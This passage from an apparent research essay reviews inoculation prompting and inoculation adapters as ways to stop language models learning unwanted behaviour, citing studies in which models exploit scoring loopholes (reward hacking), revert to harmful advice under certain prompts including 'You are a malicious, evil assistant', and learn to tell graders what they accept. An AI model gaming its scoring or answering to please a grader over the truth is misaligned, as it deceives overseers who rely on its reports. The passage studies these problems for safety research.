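Results from larger training runs look good when researchers test models without the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning. That misalignment came from *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a scoring loophole almost 100% of the time with the inoculation prompt and almost never without it.

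However, other prompts can still bring the behaviour back. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on five sets of harmful advice with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average when tested with no instruction, and 48.1% of the time when tested with the training instruction. Less direct instructions, such as requests for risky advice or unusual tips, also raised the rate.

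A trainer who looks for dangerous prompts by their resemblance to the training instruction can miss some. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" brought back misbehaviour in models that they had inoculated while training them on insecure code. Kwon and colleagues later compared two predictors of how strongly a prompt revives the behaviour: how similar its text is to the training instruction, and how similar the model's internal activity is just before it answers. For misalignment in the smaller model, the rank correlation was 0.67 for text and 0.89 for internal activity. For a habit of writing in capitals, it was −0.24 for text and 0.90 for internal activity.

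An inoculated model has therefore learned to behave well unless its internal state resembles the one it had during training. This rule is odd when stated in English, because prompts with opposite meanings can have the same effect, but it may be quite simple when stated in terms of the model's internal activity. The trainers have replaced one conditional rule with another, and they hope ordinary use won't trigger the bad behaviour. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish that similar internal activity causes the behaviour to return, and it covers only two behaviours in one family of models.

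Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights. They train the adapter on separate examples that show only the unwanted behaviour. Then they attach it to the model, hold it fixed while they train a second adapter on the task, and remove the first. This can suppress behaviour that no prompt brings out. For example, they trained models on French text in a cipher that the models couldn't initially use. With the adapter, the models learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, while inoculation prompting didn't stop them from learning it.

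The simplest version of the adapter also produced fewer and weaker surprising triggers than inoculation prompting. But across nine experiments, it retained less of the wanted behaviour. Versions that kept more of it suppressed the unwanted behaviour less and had more triggers. The confidence intervals were wide, so it isn't clear how large the improvement is.

### What the trainers have to know

The methods make different demands on the trainers' knowledge:

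| Method | Must the trainers know the unintended rule? | Do they need correct labels on hard questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the prior | No, but people must find it implausible when they see it | No, but people must be able to apply the best hypothesis to hard questions |
| Making honesty pay for itself | Yes, because one output has to follow it | Not for a tie, but some to break it |
| Evaluation-Conditioned Training | They must know how the grader errs, well enough to describe it | No, if the model takes the new label at face value |
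| Inoculation prompting | Yes, well enough to ask for it | No |
| Inoculation adapters | Yes, with examples of it | No |

Trainers can know what an unintended rule is without knowing which questions it gets wrong. They know that a model might say what its grader would accept, and that is enough to write an inoculation prompt. An adapter requires more, because someone has to recognise cases where the model gives an acceptable answer instead of a true one and use them as training examples. Christiano's tie-breaker also requires specific questions that the ordinary labellers get wrong.

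Learning the prior is the only one of these methods that could handle a shortcut nobody had anticipated, because people would judge each hypothesis as the search produced it. But it is much further from practical use than inoculation. Christiano presented it as a research proposal and wrote that he was nowhere close to a convincing argument that it was feasible.

The "no" for inoculation prompting applies only to training. Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing a prompt by measuring how strongly it brings out the unwanted behaviour, and small changes in wording can ruin the effect. To measure whether a prompt makes a model follow its grader instead of the truth, trainers need questions on which they know the grader is wrong. A few dozen may be enough, far fewer than a training set would require, but somebody has to be able to answer them.
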